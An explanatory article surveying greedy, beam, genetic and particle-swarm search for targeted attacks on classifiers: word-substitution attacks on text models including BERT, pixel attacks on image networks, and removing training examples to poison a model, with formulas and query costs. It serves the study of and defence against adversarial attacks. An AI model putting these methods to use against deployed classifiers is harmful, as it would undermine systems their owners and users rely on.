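# Genetic and Greedy Search in White-Box Targeted Attacks on Classifiers

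## Making a classifier err on one chosen case

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and a face-recognition system matches a photograph to one of the people it has on file. Developers train a classifier by fitting it to examples whose correct labels they already know. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the study of attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter.

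Some attackers want a classifier to fail as often as possible, while others want it to give one particular case a particular wrong label and otherwise work normally. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a competitor's email to be marked as spam. The retailer needs the rest of the filter to keep working, because breaking it would alert its owner. In this example, the classifier under attack is the victim, the chosen email is the target sample, and "spam" is the target class.

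The attacker can usually make only a few changes, and must choose one combination from a very large number. Greedy search adds the best single change at each step. Genetic search keeps a population of sets of changes, and repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates them.

### Five kinds of classifier

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin to the nearest training examples. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature is within each class, then multiplies those probabilities as though the features were independent. A nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN) stores the training data and gives a new case the most common label among the few examples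 closest to it. A decision tree puts the case through a series of tests, usually on one feature at a time, until it reaches a labelled leaf. Random forests and boosted ensembles combine many trees.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, SVMs and neural networks differ in how widely a single training example affects them. Deleting one example changes a nearest-neighbour classifier only in the region where that example was among the closest. It moves an SVM's boundary only if the example was a support vector. In a neural network, it can shift every weight a little.

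### Changing the input or changing the training data

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion, which alters the input to a trained model, from poisoning, which interferes with training. Evasion can be quite crude. NIST's real-world examples include a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me.

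Poisoning matters most when the attacker cannot change the input. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the retailer cannot rewrite a competitor's email, but could send emails to people inside an organisation and so add to the filter's training data. Most poisoning attacks add or alter examples, whereas an omission attack only removes them. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* that this is simpler to carry out and leaves no false data for a defender to find, but concede that a defender who knows how large the dataset should be may notice that examples are missing.

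In this literature, "targeted" can mean that the attacker has chosen which sample to attack, or which wrong class the sample should receive. Biggio and Roli use the word only for the choice of sample and call the other property error specificity, because other researchers' usage can cause confusion. NIST uses both meanings. Its "targeted poisoning" concerns a few chosen samples, while in a "targeted" evasion attack the attacker chooses the class. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks on text, that with only two classes there is no choice of wrong label. An attack can also be targeted in both senses, as in the retailer's problem.

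### The problem as a formula

Write x for the target sample, t for the target class, S for the training data and A for the training procedure, so that A(S) is the trained victim. Let P(t | x; M) be the probability that a model M assigns to class t for input x. An attacker who alters the input wants to

maximise P(t | x′; A(S)) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k,

where d measures the size of the change (the number of altered words, say) and k is the attack budget. An attacker who removes training examples wants to

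maximise P(t | x; A(S \ R)) over all R ⊆ S with |R| ≤ k,

where R is the set removed. The attack succeeds once t becomes the model's answer. Barash and colleagues add a side condition, that the victim's accuracy on other cases should change by less than some small amount.

The second problem contains another inside it. Training is itself an optimisation, and each candidate R calls for a fresh one.

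In one experiment, Barash and colleagues removed 20 examples from a training set of 400 images of handwritten digits. There are 400! / (20! × 380!) ways to do that, or about 3 × 10^33. Testing them all would take roughly 9 × 10^19 years, even at an unrealistic rate of a million trainings per second.

Attacks on text have a similar number of candidates. If a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes, each position has T + 1 options, including the original word. Excluding the unaltered text, this makes (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). Twenty words with ten substitutes each give about 7 × 10^20. If the attacker may change at most three of the twenty words, only about 1.2 million candidates remain, and an attacker with a fast model and enough time could try them all.

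Choosing which examples to remove is hard because the effect of one removal can depend on the others, so a good set need not consist of removals that look good individually. If each removal shifted the victim's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the others, the attacker could find the best twenty with 400 trial removals and a sort, despite the large number of possible combinations. Heuristic searches such as greedy and genetic search examine only a tiny fraction of the candidate sets and don't guarantee finding the best one.

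Budgets are also hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) held the poisoned share of the training data at 1%, varied the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. Removing 20 examples from 400 may therefore not be equivalent to removing 2,500 from 50,000, although both are 5%.

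### Why gradients do not settle it

When the input is an image and the classifier is a neural network, a standard shortcut is to use the gradient, the list of slopes of the model's output with respect to each pixel. It shows which way to nudge every pixel at once. Several obstacles limit its wider use.

Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount. The attacker can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a whole word, and can rank all the substitutions after a single backward pass through the model. Roth and colleagues observe that this estimate treats the model as nearly linear and every other word as fixed. They think that probably neither assumption holds in most cases, yet searches that use the estimate usually succeed. One method they describe uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then checks each entry exactly. The gradient is therefore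 a fast way to score candidates within a search, but it doesn't replace the search.

Trees and nearest-neighbour rules have no useful gradient. As *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains, many such methods divide the input space into regions and give one constant answer in each, so the slope is zero inside a region and undefined at its edge. To get a gradient, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) replaced the single nearest neighbour with a weighted average over all the training points, but the result is a different classifier.

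*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that, for an ensemble of trees, even finding an input with a positive total score is NP-complete, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into one tree, so that the total is positive only when every clause holds. This is a worst-case result, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier to attack. On a boosted ensemble for handwritten digits, the approximate method in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) took 0.237 seconds per case, compared with 375 seconds for an exact solver, but the changes it found were about twice as large as the smallest possible.

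Changing the training data adds another difficulty, because the direct way to learn the effect of removing examples is to retrain the classifier without them. This takes a lot of computation for a large network, but none for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no training phase.

Recent work has weakened this obstacle for neural networks. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) give each training example a continuous weight, rather than just including or excluding it, and differentiate through the entire training run. Ordinary training routines often produced infinite or otherwise unhelpful gradients, so the team redesigned the routines to respond more smoothly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used such gradients to predict the effect of deleting a random 1% of an image classifier's training data. Their predictions had a correlation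 of 0.96 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

Calculating the gradient takes about as much compute as training, and each gradient covers one prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the compute needed to study many predictions. An attacker with a single target sample has little need for this, since one gradient already scores every training example for that sample.

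This could be a strong tool against a smoothly trained network, but there are reasons to doubt that it replaces search. It predicts the effect of removing a set by summing the effects of its members, which again assumes that effects are additive. The reported correlations are for random deletions, whereas an attacker would choose the twenty examples deliberately. The method also needs differentiable training steps, which decision trees lack.

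### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the victim classifier's family (for example, that it is a decision tree), its configuration (the architecture and training settings), its training data, the scores it gives to each class, or its learned weights. Having one kind of knowledge does not always mean having another. Someone who can query an online service may see only scores, while someone with the developer's training script may know the configuration but never see a score. Scores are especially useful to a search method because they show how close a failed change came to succeeding, which a label alone does not.

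The attacker also has to know the target sample exactly. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, Shafahi and colleagues' attack succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 92% in the baseline test.

An attacker without access to the victim model can train a surrogate and attack that instead. How closely the surrogate matches the victim depends partly on the type of classifier. The configuration and training data completely determine a standard nearest-neighbour or Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, so an attacker who has both can make an exact copy. A neural network usually starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order, so two runs of the same script on the same data give different networks.

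A "white-box" attack usually means one made with inside knowledge of the system. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) define it as an attack with complete knowledge, and defend it as a way to study the worst case even though real attackers seldom know so much. Many studies also use the term for attacks with less than complete knowledge.

| Source | What a "white-box" attacker has |
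|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Training data, features, learning algorithm and trained weights |
| NIST | Training data, architecture and training settings; for evasion, the architecture and weights |
| Roth and colleagues | The weights, so that the attacker can compute gradients |
| Barash and colleagues | The exact configuration, plus the training data, with which the attacker trains a surrogate |
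| Schwarzschild and colleagues (transfer learning) | The weights of all but the last layer, which the victim trains afterwards on the poisoned data |

Sources can even classify the same attack differently. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the training data. NIST gives that combination as an example of a gray-box attack, its term for partial knowledge, while Schwarzschild and colleagues list the attack as white-box. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because an attacker who tampers with training data acts before the victim's final weights exist, so "knowing the weights" cannot mean the same thing as it does in an evasion attack.

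### Success rate and robust accuracy

The success rate is the fraction of attempted attacks that succeed. Its sampling error matters when two search methods score close together. Barash and colleagues repeated most of their experiments 50 times, which gives a success rate of 80% a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the victim still classifies correctly after a given attack. If a classifier gets 90 cases in 100 right, and an attack turns 45 of those into errors, its robust accuracy is 45%. An attack that is meant to make a handwritten 3 pass for a 5, but makes it pass for an 8, fails by the first measure and still lowers robust accuracy. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing attack budget, because a classifier that is more accurate with no attack may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

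Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, so a high figure may just mean that the attack was weak. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built in 2013 and tried to evade. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious samples when the detector was a nonlinear SVM, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group then designed a gradient attack for nonlinear classifiers, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were also vulnerable.

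## How greedy search builds an attack

Adaptive greedy search starts from the unaltered text, image or training set and repeats a short loop:

1. Score every allowed single change, by making it and reading off the model's probability for the target class.
2. Keep the change with the highest score.
3. Stop if the model now gives the target class, or if the attack budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, return to step 1 and score the remaining changes on top of those already made.

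The rescoring matters because one change can alter the effect of another. If a film review calls the plot both "gripping" and "thrilling", replacing either word may have little effect while the other remains. Once the attacker has replaced one, replacing the other may become the best change available.

For a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, one round takes WT model evaluations. The search can run for as many rounds as there are words, so Yoo and colleagues put the total on the order of W²T evaluations. With 100 words and ten substitutes each, that is 1,000 evaluations per round and up to 100,000 in all.

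Actual searches usually need far fewer evaluations. If each word may change only once, each round has fewer candidates than the last, and the maximum falls to 50,500. An attacker who may change only three words needs at most 2,970. The search also stops as soon as it succeeds. When Yoo and colleagues attacked the language model BERT on Yelp reviews, greedy search averaged between 810 and 3,668 evaluations per successful attack, depending on the rule for choosing substitutes.

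With training data, each evaluation is a fresh training run. In the greedy attack that Barash and colleagues designed, the attacker trains a model without each example in turn, deletes the example whose absence helps most, and repeats this with the examples that remain. Removing 20 examples from 400 therefore takes

400 + 399 + … + 381 = 20 × (400 + 381) / 2 = 7,810 retrainings.

At one second each, these retrainings would take a little over two hours. Removing the same proportion from a larger set, 2,500 examples out of 50,000, would take about 122 million retrainings, or nearly four years at the same speed.

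This attack ranks deletions by how far they lower the probability of the original class. With more than two classes, this could push the sample towards a wrong class that isn't the target.

Neural networks require even more retraining, because chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of deleting one example. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged their scores over five networks trained with different random seeds. Doing the same here would increase the number of retrainings from 7,810 to 39,050.

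### Scoring changes less often

One-pass greedy scores every change once, then applies the highest-scoring ones together. This reduces the number of retrainings in the omission attack from 7,810 to 400, and takes 1,000 evaluations for the 100-word text. However, it ignores how the chosen changes affect one another.

Greedy search with word-importance ranking, or ranked greedy, is a compromise for text. The attacker first ranks the words by how much each seems to matter, then goes through them in that fixed order. At each word, the attacker tries all T substitutes and keeps the best one given the changes already made. This takes on the order of WT evaluations, or 1,000 in the example, plus whatever computation the ranking requires.

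A simple way to rank the words is to delete each one and see how far the score moves, which takes W more evaluations. Replacing each word with a placeholder for "unknown word" takes the same number. An attacker with the weights can instead rank words by the size of the gradient at each one, which takes a single backward pass. But Roth and colleagues point out that the size alone doesn't show which substitute will help. Another method tries every substitute at every position just to produce the ranking. In 8 of the 15 experiments by Yoo and colleagues, this method used more evaluations than ordinary greedy search, even though ranking is mainly meant to save evaluations.

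The effect of ranking on the number of evaluations depends on the length of the text. With one set of substitutes, ranking words by deletion reduced the average on Yelp reviews from 810 evaluations to 189. On much shorter texts, it raised the average from 7 to 22, because ranking itself requires evaluations before the attacker changes any words.

For omission attacks, ranked greedy is the same as one-pass greedy. A training example has no substitutes, so both methods rank the examples once and remove them in order.

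Ranked greedy is the most common choice in published attacks on language models. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reimplements 16 of these attacks in one software library. Eight use ranked greedy, three use ordinary greedy search, three use genetic search and one uses beam search. The other uses particle swarm optimisation, which, like genetic search, works with a population of candidates.

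### Keeping more than one partial attack

Suppose change A raises the probability of the target class from 10% to 30%. Change B raises it only to 25%, but makes a third change, C, much more effective. Greedy search takes A and discards B. Beam search keeps the best b partial attacks after each round and extends each of them in every possible way in the next. With b = 2, it keeps B after the first round, and B and C together may then raise the probability more than any attack built on A.

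The number of evaluations rises to about bW²T, or 800,000 for the 100-word text with b = 8. In practice, beam search of that width averaged 5,546 evaluations on the Yelp reviews, compared with 810 for greedy search. Some evaluations are repeats, since changing the third word and then the seventh gives the same text as changing them in the opposite order. A program can avoid these repeats by storing the score of every text it has tried.

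| Search method | Evaluations for text | With W = 100, T = 10 | Retrainings to remove 20 of 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass greedy | WT | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ranked greedy | WT, plus the ranking | 1,000, plus the ranking | Same as one-pass |
| Adaptive greedy | W²T | 100,000 | 7,810 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | bW²T | 800,000 | Up to 59,680 |

Beam search still discards all but the best b partial attacks. Best-first search puts every partial attack in a queue and always extends the most promising one, so it can return to an earlier attempt when later ones look less promising. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) show in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* that limiting the queue to one entry gives greedy search, and limiting it to b entries gives beam search. Without a limit, the queue can grow until it covers a large part of the search space.

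A*, a form of best-first search, can prove that an attack makes the smallest possible change to the input. It ranks each partial attack by the size of the changes so far plus a lower bound on the size of the changes still needed. As long as that bound is never too high, the first successful attack to reach the front of the queue makes the smallest possible change. For a linear classifier, the bound is the distance from the current input to the decision boundary, which the attacker can calculate from the weights.

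Kulynych and colleagues tried this on a logistic-regression model that detects Twitter bots. On average, 2.2 changes to an account's features were enough to make a bot pass as human. A* extended up to 32 times fewer partial attacks than a search that ranked them only by their cost so far. Multiplying the lower bound by five made the search about a thousand times faster, while still guaranteeing a cost at most five times the minimum. Every attack this faster search found had the minimum cost when the goal was only to flip the label. Nonlinear classifiers are harder to attack this way because a valid lower bound takes far more work to calculate.

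### Estimating every change from one gradient

An attacker who has the victim's weights can avoid most of these evaluations, provided that the victim is differentiable. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for a neural network that reads text one character at a time. Each character enters the network as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place shows which character it is. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from a's place to b's. If J is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the correct label, the estimated effect of the replacement is

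change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network supply all the slopes, and the attacker only has to find the largest difference. HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label would lower the loss on that label instead.

A text of 200 characters with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Scoring them exactly takes a forward pass for each, while HotFlip estimates all the scores with one forward and one backward pass. The attacker recalculates the gradient after each replacement, so each choice takes the earlier ones into account. With a beam width of b, beam search for r replacements takes on the order of br forward and br backward passes. Exact scoring would multiply the number of forward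 passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search for their main attack and found greedy search less effective. They used one-pass greedy search to generate the many altered texts they needed to train a more robust classifier. This method ranks replacements using a single gradient and makes all the top-ranked ones at once.

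The gradient only estimates the effect of each replacement, so HotFlip+, a variant from *White-to-Black* (2019), uses the gradient to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on them. This takes many more forward passes.

For images and other numerical inputs, the corresponding method is the Jacobian saliency-map attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every class score with respect to every input feature. For each feature i, let α_i be the slope of the target class's score, and β_i the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' scores. To choose a feature to increase, the attacker calculates

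S_i = α_i × |β_i| if α_i ≥ 0 and β_i ≤ 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

A high S_i means that increasing feature i raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attacker changes the feature with the highest S_i by a set amount, recalculates the Jacobian, and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the budget runs out.

Few single pixels pass both tests, so in practice Papernot and colleagues chose pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each scores zero alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs, but the attacker can score them all from one Jacobian by adding each pair's values. On handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 32.

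The two tests are only useful on raw class scores. If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to one, so the slopes across all classes add up to zero and β_i equals −α_i. The formula then reduces to the square of α_i.

### The influence function

The matching shortcut for training data comes from statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate how a model's predictions would change without a given training example. Written for the target class's probability, the effect of removing example z is

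change in P(t | x; θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇P(t | x; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ).

Here n is the number of training examples, θ is the trained weights, and L(z; θ) is the loss on example z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. All gradients are with respect to the weights. The last term describes how z influences the weights during training. Multiplying it by H⁻¹/n estimates how far the weights would move if z were removed from training, accounting for how the other examples constrain them. Multiplying by the first gradient then estimates the resulting change in the prediction.

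The formula comes from treating removal of an example as reducing its weight in the average loss from 1/n to zero. The influence function uses the slope of the prediction with respect to that weight, measured at 1/n, and extends the line to a weight of zero.

For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by solving once for the vector s = H⁻¹∇P, using a method that never writes out the whole matrix. Each example's score is then the dot product of s and that example's gradient, so one solution is enough to score all 400 possible removals for a given target sample.

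An attacker can remove the 20 highest-scoring examples at once. This one-pass greedy search needs no trial retrainings. The attacker can also remove only the top example, retrain, recalculate the scores and repeat, which takes about 20 retrainings instead of 7,810.

The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and its predicted changes closely matched actual retraining on handwritten digits. A standard SVM doesn't, because its loss has a kink, and the estimates were much too large. Using a smoothed loss in the calculation raised the correlation with actual retraining to 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 for a neural network that had not finished converging, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, so the figure may not apply to larger ones.

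Influence estimates can correlate highly with true effects and still be wrong for the examples an attacker cares about most. Hu and colleagues note that in linear regression, the true effect of removing an example is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Leverage is higher for examples with unusual features, and at h = 0.5 the estimate is only half the true effect. An attacker who ranks examples by influence can therefore miss the best one to remove.

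### What greedy search guarantees

Each step of adaptive greedy search is the best single step available at that point if the scores are exact, but only the estimated best if they come from gradients or influence functions. Either way, the final set may not be the best of its size, and Hu and colleagues prove that greedy selection can fail even in linear regression. Adaptive greedy search also never undoes a change, so a poor first choice stays in the set.

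A weaker guarantee requires submodularity, which means that each change adds less to the score as the set of changes grows. If extra changes also never lower the score, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain for a given budget. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that attacks on some neural text classifiers are submodular under a simplifying assumption. Hu and colleagues think submodularity is unlikely when the attack removes training examples. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the score rather than the label, so 63% of the greatest possible gain may not make the classifier err.

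## How genetic search builds an attack

Greedy search extends one attack a change at a time. Genetic search works on a population of complete attacks, such as 60 altered versions of the same film review, and repeatedly breeds a new population from the better ones. Each round, or generation, follows the same steps:

1. Score every candidate with the model. This score is the candidate's fitness, usually the probability of the target class.
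2. Stop if the model already gives the fittest candidate the target class.
3. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. Pick pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
5. Combine each pair into a child (crossover).
6. Make a small random change to each child (mutation), then return to step 1 with the new population.

*POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice of parents with six candidates whose fitness ranges from 0.45 to 0.95. It uses roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness. The fittest has a 21% chance at each draw, and the least fit still has 10%. Weak candidates remain eligible because one of them may contain a useful change that the fitter ones lack.

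Another rule makes a candidate's chance of selection proportional to e^(F/τ), where F is its fitness and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly selection favours fitter candidates. At τ = 0.1, the chances for the same six candidates range from 0.3% to 45%.

Copying the fittest candidate into the next generation keeps crossover and mutation from spoiling the best attack so far. Chen and colleagues go further and let all the parents compete with the children for places in the next generation.

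### Two kinds of crossover

When the attack alters an input, crossover can mix two parents position by position. Suppose one altered review has a useful substitute at word 4 and another has one at word 40. Each word in the child comes from either parent with equal probability, so the child has a one-in-four chance of getting both substitutes. Among dozens of children, some will probably get both. For images, Chen and colleagues mix the noise added to each pixel in the same way. They use a random mask of zeros and ones to choose which parent supplies the noise at each pixel, then make a second child from the noise not used in the first.

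An older method cuts both parents at one random point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. In *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack* (2021), Yang, Yu and colleagues try every possible cut and keep the fittest child, which adds a greedy choice to crossover. They report that this reduces the number of generations. But for a 784-pixel image, each child now takes 784 evaluations instead of one, so counting generations underestimates the computation the method needs.

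A set of training examples to remove has no order, so crossover cannot mix two parents position by position. Barash and colleagues' genetic omission attack instead pools the parents' examples and randomly draws a new set of the same size. The child can therefore lose an example that both parents chose, which cannot happen in position-by-position crossover. If two sets of 20 share 10 examples, the pool holds 30, and each example, including the shared ones, has a two-in-three chance of selection.

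### Too little variety, or too much

If selection is very strong and mutation is weak, near-copies of one early high-scoring candidate soon fill the population. Crossing two near-copies just produces another, so the search stalls even if much better attacks exist. Heavy mutation with weak selection makes the search move at random, because children lose most of what made their parents good.

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the first population also limits which pixels can change. Mutation multiplies the existing noise at a few pixels by a number between 0 and 2, so a pixel that no candidate altered at the start stays unaltered. The starting noise varied in strength and in the number of pixels it covered.

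Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, found that a very high mutation rate can bring fast early progress but then leave the search stuck. They therefore start with a 50% chance of mutating each pixel and cut this by a tenth whenever 100 generations pass without improvement, down to a minimum of 10%. This took fewer evaluations than any fixed rate they tried. They also found that a larger population needs fewer generations but more evaluations in each, and settled on six candidates after a trial on 20 images.

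### A genetic attack on text

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attack text by replacing words with near-synonyms. Their mutation step has four parts:

1. Pick a word at random, with better odds for words that have more near-synonyms, and skip common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents words as points and places similar words close together. Discard any that are too far away.
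3. Keep the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best.
4. Try each of them in the text, and keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

The last part is a greedy search at a single position. It picks a word at random and uses the model's scores to choose the replacement.

The attack applies this mutation to the original text 60 times to create the first population. In each generation, it keeps the best text, selects parents with probability proportional to their fitness, builds 59 children word by word, and mutates each child once. It stops unsuccessfully after 20 generations. A result also counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of a review's words.

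Changes build up slowly under these rules because crossover gives a child, on average, as many altered words as the mean of its two parents, and mutation adds at most one more.

On 1,000 film reviews, the attack made a neural network give the wrong label 97% of the time, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it replaced three uses of "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two other substitutions. These changes switched the network's prediction from negative with 78% confidence to positive with about 60% confidence. When 20 volunteers judged 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

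For comparison, the team applied the same mutation repeatedly to a single text, which succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. The population clearly helped, but this doesn't show that genetic search beats adaptive greedy search, because the single-text version changed words at random positions. Adaptive greedy search compares every position before each change.

Crossover can also produce a text that breaks a rule both its parents obeyed. For example, two substitutions might each keep a sentence close enough in meaning to the original, but together change it too much. Yoo and colleagues' version of the attack checks every child, retries the crossover up to 20 times if the child fails, and copies one of the parents if every retry fails.

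### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm search also moves a population of candidates around, but it has no selection of parents. Each candidate, or particle, remembers the best attack it has found so far, and all of them know the best that any particle has found. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted the method to text. A particle's position is a complete altered text, and each word has a velocity v, which sets the chance of copying the word at that place from one of the remembered texts. After each round, the velocity becomes

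v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(own best) + I(swarm's best)],

where I is 1 if the particle's current word matches the word in that text and −1 if it doesn't. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A word that differs from both remembered texts gets a lower velocity, so the particle adopts their words gradually rather than all at once.

The weight ω controls how much of its old velocity a particle keeps, and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search. The chance that a particle moves towards its own best text also falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of moving towards the swarm's best text rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore separately at first and later gather around the swarm's best text. Mutation introduces new words, but becomes less likely as a text moves away from the original, and stops once half the words have changed.

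With synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, Zang and colleagues' particle swarm search fooled BERT on 96.2% of film reviews, compared with 92.9% for genetic search. Both searches used 60 candidates and at most 20 rounds, but they may still have used different numbers of evaluations.

### What the searches cost

Let g be the number of generations and p the size of the population. In the text attack, each mutation tries up to T substitutes for one word, so Yoo and colleagues estimate that genetic search needs on the order of gpT evaluations. In their version of particle swarm search, each mutation scores every substitute for every one of the W words before picking one, so the estimate rises to gpWT.

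| Search method | Evaluations | With g = 20, p = 60, W = 100, T = 10 | Average per successful attack on BERT, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive greedy | W²T | 100,000 | 810 |
| Genetic | gpT | 12,000 | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | gpWT | 1,200,000 | 20,279 |

The formula for genetic search doesn't include the length of the text. By these formulas, genetic search takes less computation than adaptive greedy search once W² exceeds gp, at about 35 words. On Yelp reviews, however, it takes more on average, because each search stops as soon as it succeeds. Greedy search often needs only a few rounds, while genetic search has to score a whole population before it makes its second change.

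When the attack removes training examples, mutation usually swaps random examples into the set to be removed without testing alternatives, so the number of retrainings doesn't depend on T. Twenty generations of 60 candidates would take about 1,200 retrainings, compared with 7,810 for adaptive greedy removal of 20 examples from 400.

### GenAttack and the methods that followed

GenAttack (2018) is a genetic attack on image classifiers, designed for an attacker who can send images to a network and see the class probabilities but not the weights. An attacker who has a copy of the network can run the same search, and the number of queries then measures only computing time.

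The search begins with six copies of the image, each with random noise on every pixel up to a fixed limit. It then repeats these steps:

1. Score each copy by the log of the target class's probability minus the log of all the other classes' probabilities combined.
2. Stop if the best copy gets the target class, and otherwise keep it.
3. Draw parents using the temperature rule.
4. Build each child pixel by pixel, taking more pixels from the fitter parent.
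5. Add random noise to some of the child's pixels, and trim any that go over the limit.

Because the probabilities add up to one, the score in step 1 ranks candidates in the same order as the target's probability. The gaps between candidates are different, however, which changes their odds of selection. The score also causes a problem in step 4, where the published formula takes a share F₁/(F₁ + F₂) of the pixels from the first parent. Scores are negative until the target's probability passes 50%. With scores of −2 and −8, the fitter parent would supply only 20% of the pixels, so a working version needs positive weights, such as the selection probabilities.

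Large images have too many pixels to search well with only six candidates. For ImageNet photographs, Alzantot and colleagues evolved the noise on a coarser grid and enlarged it to fit the image. The coarser grid and the falling mutation rate together reduced the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081.

The GenAttack paper compares its attack with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time. A full estimate for one of the test photographs would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates only part of the image at each step. The target class for each image was a wrong label chosen at random.

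| Victim | GenAttack success rate | Median queries | ZOO success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| ImageNet, with ensemble adversarial training | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, so ZOO's ImageNet figures come from the few images it attacked successfully. Ensemble adversarial training, the defence in the last row, trains the network on altered images made with other networks. It roughly doubled the number of queries GenAttack needed but stopped few of its attacks. A gradient attack with full access to the weights succeeded every time on all four victim networks.

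GenAttack also got past defences that process the image before the network sees it. It succeeded on 89% of ImageNet photographs despite JPEG compression, though with a noise limit three times as high, while ZOO never succeeded. Compression leaves no usable gradient, but GenAttack doesn't need one because it only compares scores. Another defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, so the same input gets a different score each time. GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries for each candidate and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, at a median of about 188,000 queries.

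These results are now mainly of historical interest, because simpler searches have overtaken GenAttack on images. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) keeps a single candidate and uses no crossover. Its main version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes of maximum-strength noise. It then picks a square at a random position, resets the noise there to the positive or negative limit, and keeps the change only if it improves the score. The squares shrink as the search goes on. This resembles greedy search, except that it tests one random change at a time instead of comparing all the possible changes.

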